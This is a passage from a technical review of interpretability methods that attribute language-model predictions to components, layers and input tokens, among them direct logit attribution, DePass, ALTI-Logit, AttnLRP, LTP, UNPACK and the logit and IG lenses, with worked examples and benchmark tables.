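We can compute a component's correct direct effect by subtracting its vector from the final stream, normalising again and taking the dot product. This takes very little compute because none of the layers have to run again. Researchers can report this number alongside the attribution, but the effects of all the components won't generally add up to the logit.

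#### What else changed without LayerNorm

Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm was a major source of the method's errors, because the gradient vanishes when a patch changes only the length of the residual stream. Baroni and colleagues tested this by patching the residual stream before each layer on 480 prompts from the indirect object task, in which GPT-2 must choose the right name. The estimates were about as inaccurate without LayerNorm as with it (the average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers), so the errors probably come from the other nonlinear parts of the model.

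The paper also examines three neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium that add nearly the same amount to every logit. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities, so these neurons should be useless. But replacing their activity with its average raised the loss in the original model, while it had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. This fits an earlier theory that these "confidence neurons" make the residual stream vector longer, so that the final normalisation shrinks the differences between logits and the model becomes less certain. Direct logit attribution with a frozen scale would miss this effect.

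Removing LayerNorm made GPT-2 Medium more overconfident, and the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The removal also stopped the vector at the first token from growing to several times its usual length in an early layer, as it does in the original model. We therefore can't assume that an exact explanation of the altered model also holds for the original.

### What carries over to current models

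These experiments don't show how large the error is in current models. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all keep RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The 49% comes from the attention heads of a model with 124 million parameters. In a model with thousands of heads, a typical head has less influence on the length of the residual stream vector, so its error may well be smaller. A component that writes a very long vector could still have a large error.

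It is also unclear whether the removal procedure would work on a large modern model, since follow-up work has used only small ones. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalisations from a GPT-2-sized model with a modified attention function, and the loss rose by only 0.0087. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) gradually removes normalisation during training. In models with up to 30 million parameters, removing it everywhere except before the readout raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%.

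They found the final normalisation the hardest to remove. While it is in place, making the last vector longer doesn't change the logits. Without it, once the correct token is ahead, a longer vector always lowers the loss, so training pushes the logits up without limit. A penalty that keeps the vector near a fixed length could prevent this, but they recommend keeping the final normalisation.

The final normalisation is the only one that matters for direct logit attribution, because the method takes each component's output as given and so leaves the normalisations inside the network out of the calculation. A model built as Kanavalau and colleagues recommend would be more linear inside, but its attributions would still differ from the direct effects because it keeps the final normalisation.

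Even when measured perfectly, the direct effect leaves out everything a component does through later layers. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits as $W_U(a+R(a))$, where $a$ is a head's output, $R(a)$ is everything the later layers add, and $W_U$ contains the directions of all tokens. He calls $W_U a$ the direct effect and $W_U R(a)$ the indirect effect. But $W_U R(a)$ includes what the later layers would add even without the head, so the head's indirect effect is the change, $W_U(R(a)-R(0))$.

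### Which layers write a wrong sign

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, compare attributions with the effects of removing components in five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. They study determinants of 4×4 matrices and integrals that require integration by parts, in cases where the model goes wrong by writing a single incorrect plus or minus sign. They replay the model's solution up to that sign and divide the logit difference between the wrong sign and the correct one among the model's components. A logit difference suits this case because only two tokens are plausible.

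The largest contributions come mostly from a few MLP layers near the end of each network. In Llama-3.3-70B, layer 79 pushes towards whichever sign the model is about to write. In Qwen2.5-72B, however, layer 75 pushes towards a minus on determinants even when the model writes a plus, so the model gets a plus right only when a nearby layer outweighs layer 75.

Removing part of the components' output confirmed some of this. Agarwal and colleagues took five late MLP layers in each model and removed the part of their output along the direction separating minus from plus. On new determinant problems, this reduced the wrong sign's lead by 4.25 logits in Llama and 2.52 in Qwen, compared with 0.67 and 0.42 for random sets of five layers. In Phi-4, it reduced the lead by only 0.19, and using random layers had a larger effect.

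The attention heads' shares always added up exactly to their layer's share, but the attributions to individual heads failed in both directions. One head in Phi-4 contributed 2.89 logits to the wrong sign on determinants and 3.99 on integrals, more than any MLP layer in that model. Removing it lowered the wrong sign's lead by only 0.46 and 0.23, and by almost nothing in a repeat test. Later components may have made up for the loss, which a frozen readout can't detect.

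In Gemma-3-27B, two heads in layer 60 contributed almost exactly zero. Yet on new integration problems, removing one of them lowered the wrong sign's lead by 0.45 logits, and removing the other raised it by 0.51. Agarwal and colleagues think these heads act through the MLP layers after them, so their influence is counted in those layers' contributions.

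## Tracing a transformer's output back to the input tokens

Several methods published since 2023 trace a prediction back to the input tokens by tracking each token's contribution separately through every layer. Splitting a logit among attention heads and MLP layers doesn't show which tokens the prediction came from. Splitting it over positions doesn't either, because attention mixes information from different tokens at each position.

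### One piece per token

These methods write the vector at each position as a sum of pieces. For position $i$ after layer $l$,

$$x_i^{\,l} = b_i^{\,l} + \sum_{k\le i} x_{i,k}^{\,l},$$

where $x_{i,k}^{\,l}$ is the piece that came from input token $k$, and $b_i^{\,l}$ collects the model's bias terms. Before the first layer, each position holds one piece, its own embedding, and all its other pieces are zero.

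Each operation in the network must then act on the pieces separately and still give the correct total. The normalisation divides every piece by the scale $s$ of the whole vector, which the methods freeze. An attention head with frozen weights is linear, so it can collect the pieces of token $k$ from all the positions it attends to:

$$\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,M\,\hat x_{j,k}^{\,l}$$

Here $\hat x$ is the normalised piece and $M$ is the head's matrix. In "The capital of France is", if a head at "is" puts a weight of 0.3 on "France", it adds 0.3 times the vector it computes from "France" to the piece for "France" at "is". At the end, the readout (with its scale frozen as well) turns each piece into a number, and these numbers plus the bias term add up to the logit.

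### Three ways to split a neuron

The MLP layers are harder, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to a sum $a=\sum_k a_k$ of contributions from all the pieces. Freezing alone doesn't determine how to divide $\sigma(a)$ among them.

*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) replaces the activation function with its tangent line at the neuron's pre-activation value $a$. Token $k$ gets $\sigma'(a)\,a_k$, and the tangent's intercept, $\sigma(a)-\sigma'(a)\,a$, goes to the bias term. The tangent meets the curve at $a$, so the terms still sum exactly to $\sigma(a)$.

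*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) uses the fact that common activation functions have the form $a\,\phi(a)$, the input times a factor between 0 and 1. Golden holds the factor fixed, so token $k$, which contributes $a_k$ to the input, gets $\phi(a)\,a_k$ of the output, with no intercept left over.

*DePass* freezes the neuron's entire output and divides it by a softmax over the tokens:

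$$\text{share of token } k = \frac{\exp(a_k)}{\sum_{m}\exp(a_m)}\;\sigma(a)$$

If a neuron with the GELU activation function receives 1.5 from token A and −0.5 from token B, its total input is 1 and its output is 0.841.

| | Token A | Token B | Bias term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent line (Oh and Schuler) | 1.625 | −0.542 | −0.242 | 0.841 |
| Frozen factor (Golden) | 1.262 | −0.421 | 0 | 0.841 |
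| Softmax (DePass) | 0.741 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.841 |
| Drop in output when the piece is removed | 0.996 | −0.558 | – | 0.437 |

All three splits are exact, but none matches the effects of removal. The softmax split gives token B a positive share even though B lowers the neuron's output, because softmax weights are always positive. It also credits a token that contributes nothing to the neuron's input, because $\exp(0)=1$. Taken literally, the formula even credits later tokens, which a left-to-right model cannot have used at that position.

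The softmax also makes the shares depend on how finely we divide the text. Merging two tokens into one adds their shares under the other two rules, but not under the softmax, because $\exp(a_1+a_2)$ differs from $\exp(a_1)+\exp(a_2)$. In an example from *DePass*, "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", the fragments "Catal" and "onia" score 6.16 and 1.27, a total of 7.43. "Catalonia" scores 6.38 when treated as one unit, and most of the other words gain a little. The scores for the whole text add up to about 26.2 either way.

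*DePass* describes the rule as heuristic and supports it with a test on Llama-2-7B. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores changed the probability of the correct answer by 80.8% with the softmax rule, 59.4% with a rule that divides each activation in proportion to the pieces, and 64.8% with a third rule. Completeness doesn't determine which rule to use, but the choice made a difference of up to 21 points. The softmax rule worked best on the whole model, although it looks worst on a single neuron. One possible reason is that softmax shares can't become large and cancel each other out, as positive and negative pieces can over many layers.

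### Collocations and importance

Oh and Schuler use their split to measure how much each earlier word matters to the next one. They subtract the word's share from the logits, apply the softmax again, and record how much the log probability of the actual next word falls. This needs only one run of the model, but it differs from deleting the word because the attention weights and everything else the word influenced stay the same.

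They computed this measure with the 125-million-parameter version of OPT, an open language model, on 9,603 sentences from one collection of news and other text and 1,700 from another. It correlated only weakly with attention weights and the size of gradients. Gradients of the log probability have a known flaw: they approach zero when the model is nearly certain of the next word, regardless of which words made it certain.

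In a regression analysis, the words with the highest importance were mainly those that often occur together with the predicted word, followed by words linked to it by grammar or by reference to the same person or thing. That ordering is plausible for a small model, but treating the attention weights as fixed may have influenced it. This method assigns little importance to a word that mostly affects where the model attends, and grammatical words may well work that way more often than "Barack" does before "Obama".

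### A linear map for one input

Golden carries the same idea to its conclusion and writes the model's final vector $y$ as a sum of matrices times embeddings:

$$y = \sum_{i} J_i^{+}(x)\,x_i$$

The matrices come from automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients in training. The software treats the attention weights, the normalisation scales and part of each activation as constants, which programmers call detaching them, and then takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input embedding. The result is called the detached Jacobian. In Llama 3.2 3B, it contains a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix for each input token. Multiplying $y$ by an output token's readout direction gives that token's logit, split into contributions from each input token.

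The reconstruction is about as exact as the arithmetic allows. In models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, its relative error was around $10^{-6}$ with 32-bit numbers and $10^{-3}$ with 16-bit numbers. Golden's later version of the work, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports an error below $10^{-13}$ with 64-bit numbers. The error shrinks as the precision rises because it is rounding error. The ordinary Jacobian, computed with nothing frozen, does not reconstruct the output.

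"Locally linear" is a confusing name for this. It usually describes a function that follows the same straight line for nearby inputs. Golden's matrices reproduce the output only at the exact input for which he computed them, and he says they would be extremely different a short distance away. Predicting the effect of a small change in an embedding requires the ordinary Jacobian, which includes the resulting changes in attention and normalisation that the detached Jacobian leaves out.

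The map isn't unique either. Llama's MLP layers use a gated activation called SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers:

$$\mathrm{Swish}(g)\cdot u, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(g)=g\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(g)$$

Golden freezes $\mathrm{Swish}(g)$ and keeps $u$ as the variable. Suppose token A alone supplies $g=2$ and token B alone supplies $u=3$. The output is about 5.28, and Golden's rule assigns all of it to token B. If we instead freeze $u$ and the sigmoid and keep $g$ as the variable, the map is equally linear and exact, but it assigns the whole output to token A. As with the product in the first section, the whole output is an interaction between the two factors.

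Golden mostly uses the matrices to study what the model computes. A few directions account for most of what each matrix does, and many of them correspond to words related to the prompt or to likely next words. He also mixed the output of the matrices for "The Golden Gate" into a middle layer while the model continued other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then completed "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. These pilot results, from a handful of examples, show that the matrices contain usable information about a topic, but they don't test whether each token's share is right.

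### Tracing by proportions

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALTI-Logit. The method starts with the previous section's split of each head's contribution over positions, which gives how much each layer's attention adds to the logit from each position. It then estimates what proportion of the vector at each position came from each input token, instead of carrying whole vectors through the network.

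To calculate what proportion of each vector comes from each input token, the paper treats every vector as a mixture of the vectors one layer below, with coefficients that sum to 1. Multiplying the coefficients of successive layers gives the proportions of the original tokens. In the paper's example, one position adds 10 logits to the next word "time" and another adds 4. The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so it is credited with $10\cdot\tfrac12+4\cdot\tfrac14=6$ logits.

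A single proportion for a whole vector is a crude measure. Suppose a position holds the subject of a sentence from one token and the tense from another, in equal amounts. If the readout uses only the tense, ALTI-Logit still gives each token half the credit, while a method that kept each token's part of the vector separate would give all of it to the token that supplied the tense. The attributions add up to the correct total in both cases because the proportions sum to 1.

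The decomposition has separate terms for whatever the MLP layers add to the logit at the last position, so the token scores add up to the logit only when these terms are included. This arguably misrepresents the model less than dividing the MLP output among the tokens by a rule, but it leaves part of the prediction unattributed to any token.

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on grammar. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small gives "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have". ALTI-Logit attributes this difference mainly to "report", the subject that the verb must agree with. Gradient methods and erasure, which deletes each word and reruns the model, attributed it mainly to other words and disagreed with one another. Across nine sets of grammar test sentences and two other datasets, ALTI-Logit and a simpler version without the mixing step ranked the grammatically relevant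 word higher than the other methods did. The mixing step helped most when that word was far from the verb.

This test assumes that the model follows the grammar rule. Erasure measures what the model does when a word is deleted, so when it disagrees with ALTI-Logit, either method could be misleading. Deleting the word may have left an ungrammatical sentence that the model handles oddly, or the model may have relied on something other than "report". Agreement with the rule doesn't show which explanation is correct. However, Ferrando and colleagues found that the relevant word contributed less when the model preferred the wrong form, which is better evidence that the scores track something in the model.

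Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure the mixing within one attention layer more carefully. If $o_i$ is the layer's output at position $i$ and $v_j$ is what a head reads from position $j$, the contribution weight is

$$c_{ij}=\frac{o_i\cdot(A_{ij}v_j)}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2}=A_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(o_i,v_j).$$

These weights sum to 1 over all heads and positions, but unlike attention weights they can be negative. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on a value of −0.1 and 10% on a value of 3. The output is $-0.09+0.3=0.21$. The first position lowers the output even though it gets most of the attention, so its contribution weight is −0.43, while the second position's is 1.43.

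Something similar happens in real models, where many heads put most of their attention on the first token. Cunningham and Cirone found that these attention sinks contribute little to the output and tend to point away from the other tokens, which dampens weak signals. They also removed the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring values, excluding the sinks, at each layer in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and let the later layers recompute. Contribution weights identified the important tokens better than attention weights at every removal rate, with or without an adjustment for the length of the values. However, contribution weights measure alignment with the layer's output, not with any logit, and they still take the attention weights as given.

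### Removing tokens and masking misinformation

*DePass* has the most extensive tests among the methods that freeze attention. For "The capital of France is" with the answer "Paris", it gives "capital" a score of 8.94 and "France" 5.06. These scores split the logit for "Paris" alone, so they don't measure how much each token favors "Paris" over other continuations. For the continuation "known", "capital" gets 6.00 and "France" gets 1.80. If we subtract these from the scores for "Paris", "France" contributes 3.26 to the preference for "Paris" over "known" and "capital" contributes 2.94.

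The main test removed the highest-scoring tokens from the prompt and reran the model, so it compared the scores with total effects. In Llama-2-13B, on factual prompts and the indirect object task, removing the tokens ranked highest by DePass changed the probability of the answer more than removing those ranked highest by gradients, integrated gradients or attention weights. When only the highest-scoring tokens were kept, the methods did about equally well, with those based on attention weights slightly ahead. The measure is the absolute change in probability, so a removal that makes the answer more likely counts the same as one that makes it less likely.

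In a more practical experiment, the researchers gave models a question together with a false claim, and trained simple classifiers to recognise untruthful content from the models' hidden states. TACS, an earlier method, removes the tokens at the positions the classifiers flag. DePass instead traces the flagged states back to the input tokens that contributed most to them, and removes the same number of those.

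| Accuracy (%) | No claim | False claim | With TACS | With DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | 57.5 | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CounterFact | 60.6 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, CounterFact | 72.2 | 9.5 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, CounterFact | 39.4 | 6.5 | 23.9 | 29.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, TruthfulQA | 66.1 | 33.1 | 43.6 | 46.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, TruthfulQA | 90.0 | 65.6 | 74.5 | 76.9 |
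| Qwen2-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 71.2 | 46.1 | 60.1 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2-7B, TruthfulQA | 77.2 | 47.3 | 68.4 | 64.9 |

DePass did better than TACS in ten of the twelve comparisons in the full results, often by a wide margin on CounterFact, a set of simple facts. TACS did better in the other two, which tested the Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA questions had two answer options, so the 46.5% for Llama-2-7B is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

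These results are decent evidence that tracing states back to tokens is useful. The word that introduces a falsehood is often not the word at which the model's state looks untruthful, and DePass can distinguish the two. But removing tokens tests only whether the method ranks the right tokens highest. A method could pass even if its shares were the wrong size, or had the wrong sign for low-ranked tokens.

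### What frozen attention hides

Every method so far takes the attention weights as given, so a token gets credit for the information it supplies and none for deciding where the model looks. Consider one attention head at the last position of a three-token text, and ignore everything else in the model. The last token is the query, which determines how strongly the head attends to each position. It gives weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 to three values that add +5, −5 and 0 to a logit, the last value being its own:

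$$0.98\cdot 5+0.01\cdot(-5)+0.01\cdot 0=4.85$$

Frozen attention assigns the three tokens shares of 4.90, −0.05 and 0, with the 0 belonging to the query token. Yet replacing the query token with one that swaps the first two attention weights, and whose own value is still 0, moves the logit by 9.70, from 4.85 to −4.85.

*A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) derives the exact effect of a small change in each token and separates it into two routes. Changing the query token alters its match with every key, the vector at each position that the query is compared with. Changing another token alters only the query's match with that token's key, although the softmax then shifts all the weights. When a token attends to itself, changing it has an effect through both routes.

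This gap matters in the indirect object task, where the model reads "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" and should answer "Alice". Researchers who traced GPT-2 Small's solution in 2022 found that the repeated "Bob" affects the answer largely through queries. Some heads detect the repetition, and others use it to change the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output, so that the copying heads attend less to "Bob". A method with frozen attention records where the copying heads attended but does not attribute any of that to the repetition.

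*DePass* acknowledges this limit and explains why it is hard to remove. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and each of these is a sum with one piece per token. Expanding the product gives one term for every pair of tokens, so a text of 100 tokens would need 10,000 terms for a single score.

### Crediting the choice of where to attend

Newer methods avoid the pairs by passing credit backwards from the logit. They build on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which redistributes the output one layer at a time back to the input. CP-LRP, a version for transformers, still treats the attention weights as constants, but AttnLRP (2024) passes credit through them too. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes AttnLRP as splitting the credit for each product of an attention weight and a value equally between the two. The weight's share then passes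 back through the softmax to the attention scores, where it is split equally between the query and the key.

The softmax step breaks completeness. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that AttnLRP's rule for softmax amounts to multiplying the gradient by the input, which doesn't conserve total relevance. A softmax gives nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so one can treat the missing amount as a bias that belongs to no token.

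*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same treatment of the softmax in a faster method, LTP. LTP starts with the target word's readout direction and carries it backwards through the network. At every attention head it combines a query path, a key path and a value path, with default weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. In gated MLP layers it gives half the weight to each of the two factors, whereas Golden's map gives all of it to one.

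*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) presents UNPACK, a method that divides a head's credit among the positions it attended to, then splits each position's credit equally among the query, key and value. It sends no credit through the softmax.

We can apply these rules to the three-token example, where the attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 correspond to scores of about 4.585, 0 and 0. In the last row, we replace each token in turn with a vector of zeros, which sets its query, key and value to zero.

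| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Query token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention | 4.90 | −0.05 | 0 | 4.85 |
| AttnLRP, LTP | 2.62 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 2.76 |
| UNPACK | 3.27 | −0.03 | 1.62 | 4.85 |
| Drop in the logit when zeros replace the token | 6.52 | −0.05 | 4.85 | 11.32 |

AttnLRP and LTP do credit the query token, but with only 0.17 logits, and they lose 2.09 logits along the way. This happens because the softmax saturates, like the flattening function in the first section. At a weight of 0.98 it is nearly flat, so its gradient is close to zero. The more a query concentrates attention on one position, the less credit a gradient gives it for doing so. UNPACK's 1.62 is larger only because the method always gives the query a third.

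#### What the newer methods give up

The losses are substantial in a full model. Jantsch and colleagues summed LTP's token shares on 200 factual prompts and found a normalised error of 0.73, where 0 means the shares add up to the logit. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave an error of 1.01. Each layer absorbed only about 2.3%, but these losses accumulate over dozens of layers. LTP's shares are therefore useful for ranking tokens, but they don't measure how many logits each token contributed.

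UNPACK instead loses credit because it limits how small its divisor can get. When positive and negative parts nearly cancel, dividing by their small sum would inflate both, so Chen and colleagues keep the divisor at or above 80% of the sum of their absolute values. For example, if a credit of 1 is split between parts of 3 and −2, the exact shares are 3 and −2. UNPACK divides by 4 instead of 1 and passes on 0.75 and −0.5, which add up to 0.25, so three quarters of the credit is lost.

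Both methods also need weights that the model doesn't determine. Jantsch and colleagues varied LTP's weights on factual prompts. Rankings of input tokens were best when the value path and its counterpart in the MLP got 50% to 70% of the weight, which suggests that crediting the attention scores and gates does help. Rankings of heads and neurons were best at about 20%. They chose 50% as a compromise. Because the best weight depends on what is being ranked, it is a tuning parameter, and the shares it produces have no fixed meaning.

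#### Do they find the right tokens?

Jantsch and colleagues compared the methods by replacing the embeddings of some tokens with zeros and measuring the probability of the correct answer. Their summary score is this probability when only the highest-scoring tokens are kept, minus the probability when those tokens are removed. They tested on factual prompts (Known 1000), questions about a passage (SQuAD) and film reviews (IMDb).

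| Llama-3.1-8B (higher is better) | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention weights, average | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

LTP comes first on every dataset, though average attention weights nearly match it on SQuAD. DePass does worse than plain attention weights throughout, and worse than a random order on film reviews. These results conflict with the DePass paper's own tests, in which DePass beat attention weights at finding the tokens whose removal matters. The two sets of experiments used different models, and the DePass tests involved deleting tokens from the text instead of setting their embeddings to zero. Jantsch and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the gap on reviews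 is too large to dismiss. DePass could plausibly do badly there because sentiment is spread over many words and its softmax gives positive credit even to words that push toward the opposite sentiment.

LTP is also much faster than DePass, taking 129 seconds on SQuAD compared with 5,452, because it carries one direction backwards instead of a separate piece for every token.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on 300 sentences with GPT-2 Small. They set embeddings to zero in order of importance, once from the most important and once from the least, and measured the area between the two probability curves. UNPACK scored 0.085, AttnLRP 0.066, and CP-LRP, which freezes attention, came last at 0.049. But Information Flow Routes, an older method, scored 0.084 even though its scores don't depend on which word the model is predicting, so the test mostly measures whether a method picks out generally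 important words.

In a more specific comparison on the indirect object task, Chen and colleagues measured how much credit the second "Bob" gets for predicting "Bob", which the model should avoid. They compared this with prompts in which no name repeats, and with the credit the same position gets for an unrelated name. On their scale, 0 means the repeated name keeps all the credit it would get from copying, and 1 means suppression has removed all of it. CP-LRP scored 0.67, AttnLRP 0.89 and UNPACK 1.09. The order fits the idea that freezing attention hides part of the suppression, but nobody knows the correct value, and they don't claim that a higher score is better.

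The strongest result is that UNPACK recovers both the connection between heads and the branch it uses, which frozen attention can't do. UNPACK labels each step with the branch it took, so it can list the heads that feed the queries of the name-copying heads separately from those that feed their keys. The heads that earlier researchers had identified by experiment appeared on the query list every time, with a median rank of 1, but on the key list only 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10.

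However, the rankings left out the heads in the model's first layer, and some rankings get worse when those heads are included. First-layer heads received high credit on every prompt, whether or not a name repeated. Chen and colleagues could distinguish them from the heads that mattered only by running matched prompts without a repeated name. On those prompts, the known heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared on the lists 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the first-layer heads appeared about as often as before. The researchers could not run this check on a second known circuit, in which GPT-2 picks a later year, because they had no such matched prompts for it.

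## Splitting a probability across layers

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, but the methods so far divide a logit into shares. Those shares can't be converted into shares of the probability, because the softmax is nonlinear and depends on the logits of all the tokens.

Suppose that only two tokens are plausible. The probability of the first then depends only on its lead, meaning its logit minus the other token's logit. The table shows what happens when a layer adds 2 to the lead:

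| Lead before | Lead after | Probability before | Probability after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −4 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.016 |

The same change in logits shifts the probability about 30 times as much in the middle row as in the other two. A token's probability can also change while its own logit stays the same. If two tokens both have logit 0 and a layer lowers the second token's logit by 2, the first token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.881, but a split of the first token's logit attributes none of that rise to the layer.

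The order of the components also matters, as with the tanh in the first section. If two identical components each add 2 to a lead of −4, the first raises the probability by 0.101 and the second by 0.381. But a transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so we can measure how the probability changes from one layer to the next.

### Reading a prediction at every layer

To do this we need a probability at each layer, although the model computes one only at the end. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed a way to get one in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The logit lens takes the residual stream vector $h_l$ after layer $l$ and feeds it straight into the model's final readout, skipping all the layers in between. In its usual form, with the final normalisation included, the reading for token $y$ is

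$$f(h_l) = \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\cdot d_y\big)}{\sum_w \exp\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\cdot d_w\big)},$$

where $d_w$ is the readout direction of token $w$. After the last layer, the reading is the model's actual output probability. At earlier layers it is a provisional prediction, the one the model would make if it stopped there.

nostalgebraist tried this on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. The readings usually started as nonsense or shallow guesses and converged on the final prediction, often long before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later changed to the correct "oregressive". Other predictions appeared much later. When a text repeated a phrase containing the word "plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed it only in the very last layers. The information needed to copy the word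 must have been somewhere in the model before that, in a form the lens couldn't read.

### IG-Lens subtracts successive readings

The changes in the reading from one layer to the next sum to the final probability minus the first reading, by the telescoping identity. The sum of the readings themselves has no useful meaning.

Nguyen arrives at these differences through integrated gradients. IG-Lens starts from a baseline vector $h_0$, by default an average over the sequence, and draws a straight line from there to the first chosen layer's vector, then to the next, and so on to the last. The share of the $j$-th chosen layer is the gradient of the reading, added up along the line that ends at that layer:

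$$\int_0^1 \nabla f\big(h_{j-1} + a(h_j-h_{j-1})\big)\cdot(h_j-h_{j-1})\,da$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this integral equals $f(h_j)-f(h_{j-1})$, so the shares of all $k$ chosen layers telescope to $f(h_k)-f(h_0)$.

A computer would normally approximate the integral with a finite number of steps, which can be very inaccurate. Suppose the lead rises steadily from −4 to 4 along one segment, so the probability rises by 0.964. A single step that uses the gradient at the midpoint gives 2, which is impossible for a change in probability. Four steps give 0.967. Nguyen avoids this error by crediting each step with the observed change in $f$ instead of its gradient. These changes telescope within the segment, so the result is the same for 4 steps, 64 steps or a single subtraction.

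The integration is therefore unnecessary, since we get the same shares by running the logit lens at two layers and subtracting. Nguyen lists as advantages that the softmax and the normalisation are inside the integral, and that steps which don't move the output receive no credit. Neither affects a layer's exact share, which depends only on the two readings. He also criticises the logit lens as a biased estimate of the probability at each layer, but IG-Lens uses the same readings, so any bias in them carries over to the shares.

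### The shares depend on which layers we choose

Nguyen illustrates the method with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with 16 layers. Asked "What is the capital of Vietnam?", it answered "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi.", with "Hanoi" split into two tokens. He chose layers 12 to 16:

| Token | Up to layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.710 | 0.213 | 0.936 |
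| capital | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| Vietnam | 0.504 | 0.041 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.119 | 1.000 |
| is | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 1.000 |
| H | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.704 | 0.277 | 0.984 |
| anoi | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 | 1.000 |

IG-Lens attributes the first column to layer 12, but the column covers everything from the baseline up to that layer. The 0.959 for "capital" could have come from layer 3. If we leave out a layer, its share is added to that of the next chosen layer. For "anoi", layer 16 gets 0.590 in the table, 0.780 if we drop layer 15, and 0.975 if we keep only layers 12 and 16. The shares sum to 1.000 in every case. Nguyen acknowledges that each share is conditional on the previous chosen layer. Including every layer would remove the need to choose and would take little extra computation.

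He also derives an onset layer for each token, the earliest layer by which the absolute shares add up to half their total. For "Vietnam" this is layer 12, where the first column barely passes the threshold at 0.504. A 60% threshold would move the onset to layer 14. No token in this example can have an onset before layer 12, because that is the earliest layer chosen.

A negative share, such as the −0.081 for "capital", means that the reading fell after that layer. Rana found a clearer case with the logit lens in the experiment on forbidden words. The forbidden word's probability stayed near zero until about layer 21 of 28 and then climbed. When the model followed the instruction, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell, so a split over layers would give the last few layers negative shares. When the model failed, the probability kept rising, and those layers would get positive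 shares.

The choice of scale also affects how much each layer appears to contribute, because the differences between layers add up to the total change for any function of the reading. Suppose the probability goes from 0.001 to 0.1 in one layer and from 0.1 to 0.9 in the next. The second layer contributes far more in probability (0.8 against 0.099), but the first contributes more in log probability (4.61 against 2.20). Probability is easy to interpret, but it makes it easy to miss layers that raise a token from extremely unlikely to only somewhat unlikely.

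### A different lens gives different shares

The logit lens assumes that vectors in the middle of the network use the same coordinates as vectors at the end. As nostalgebraist pointed out, this isn't guaranteed. One could build a model that does the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then produce nonsense. The two models would give identical outputs, but differences between lens readings would assign different shares to their layers, even though each set of shares would add up to the full total.

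Other lenses try to correct for the change in coordinates. The tuned lens learns a separate map for each layer that converts that layer's vectors to the format the readout expects. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the raw logit lens decoded the middle layers with 5% to 8% accuracy, compared with 30% to 36% for a learned lens. When the task was to complete "best" with "worst", the learned lens also made the relevant processing visible six layers earlier.

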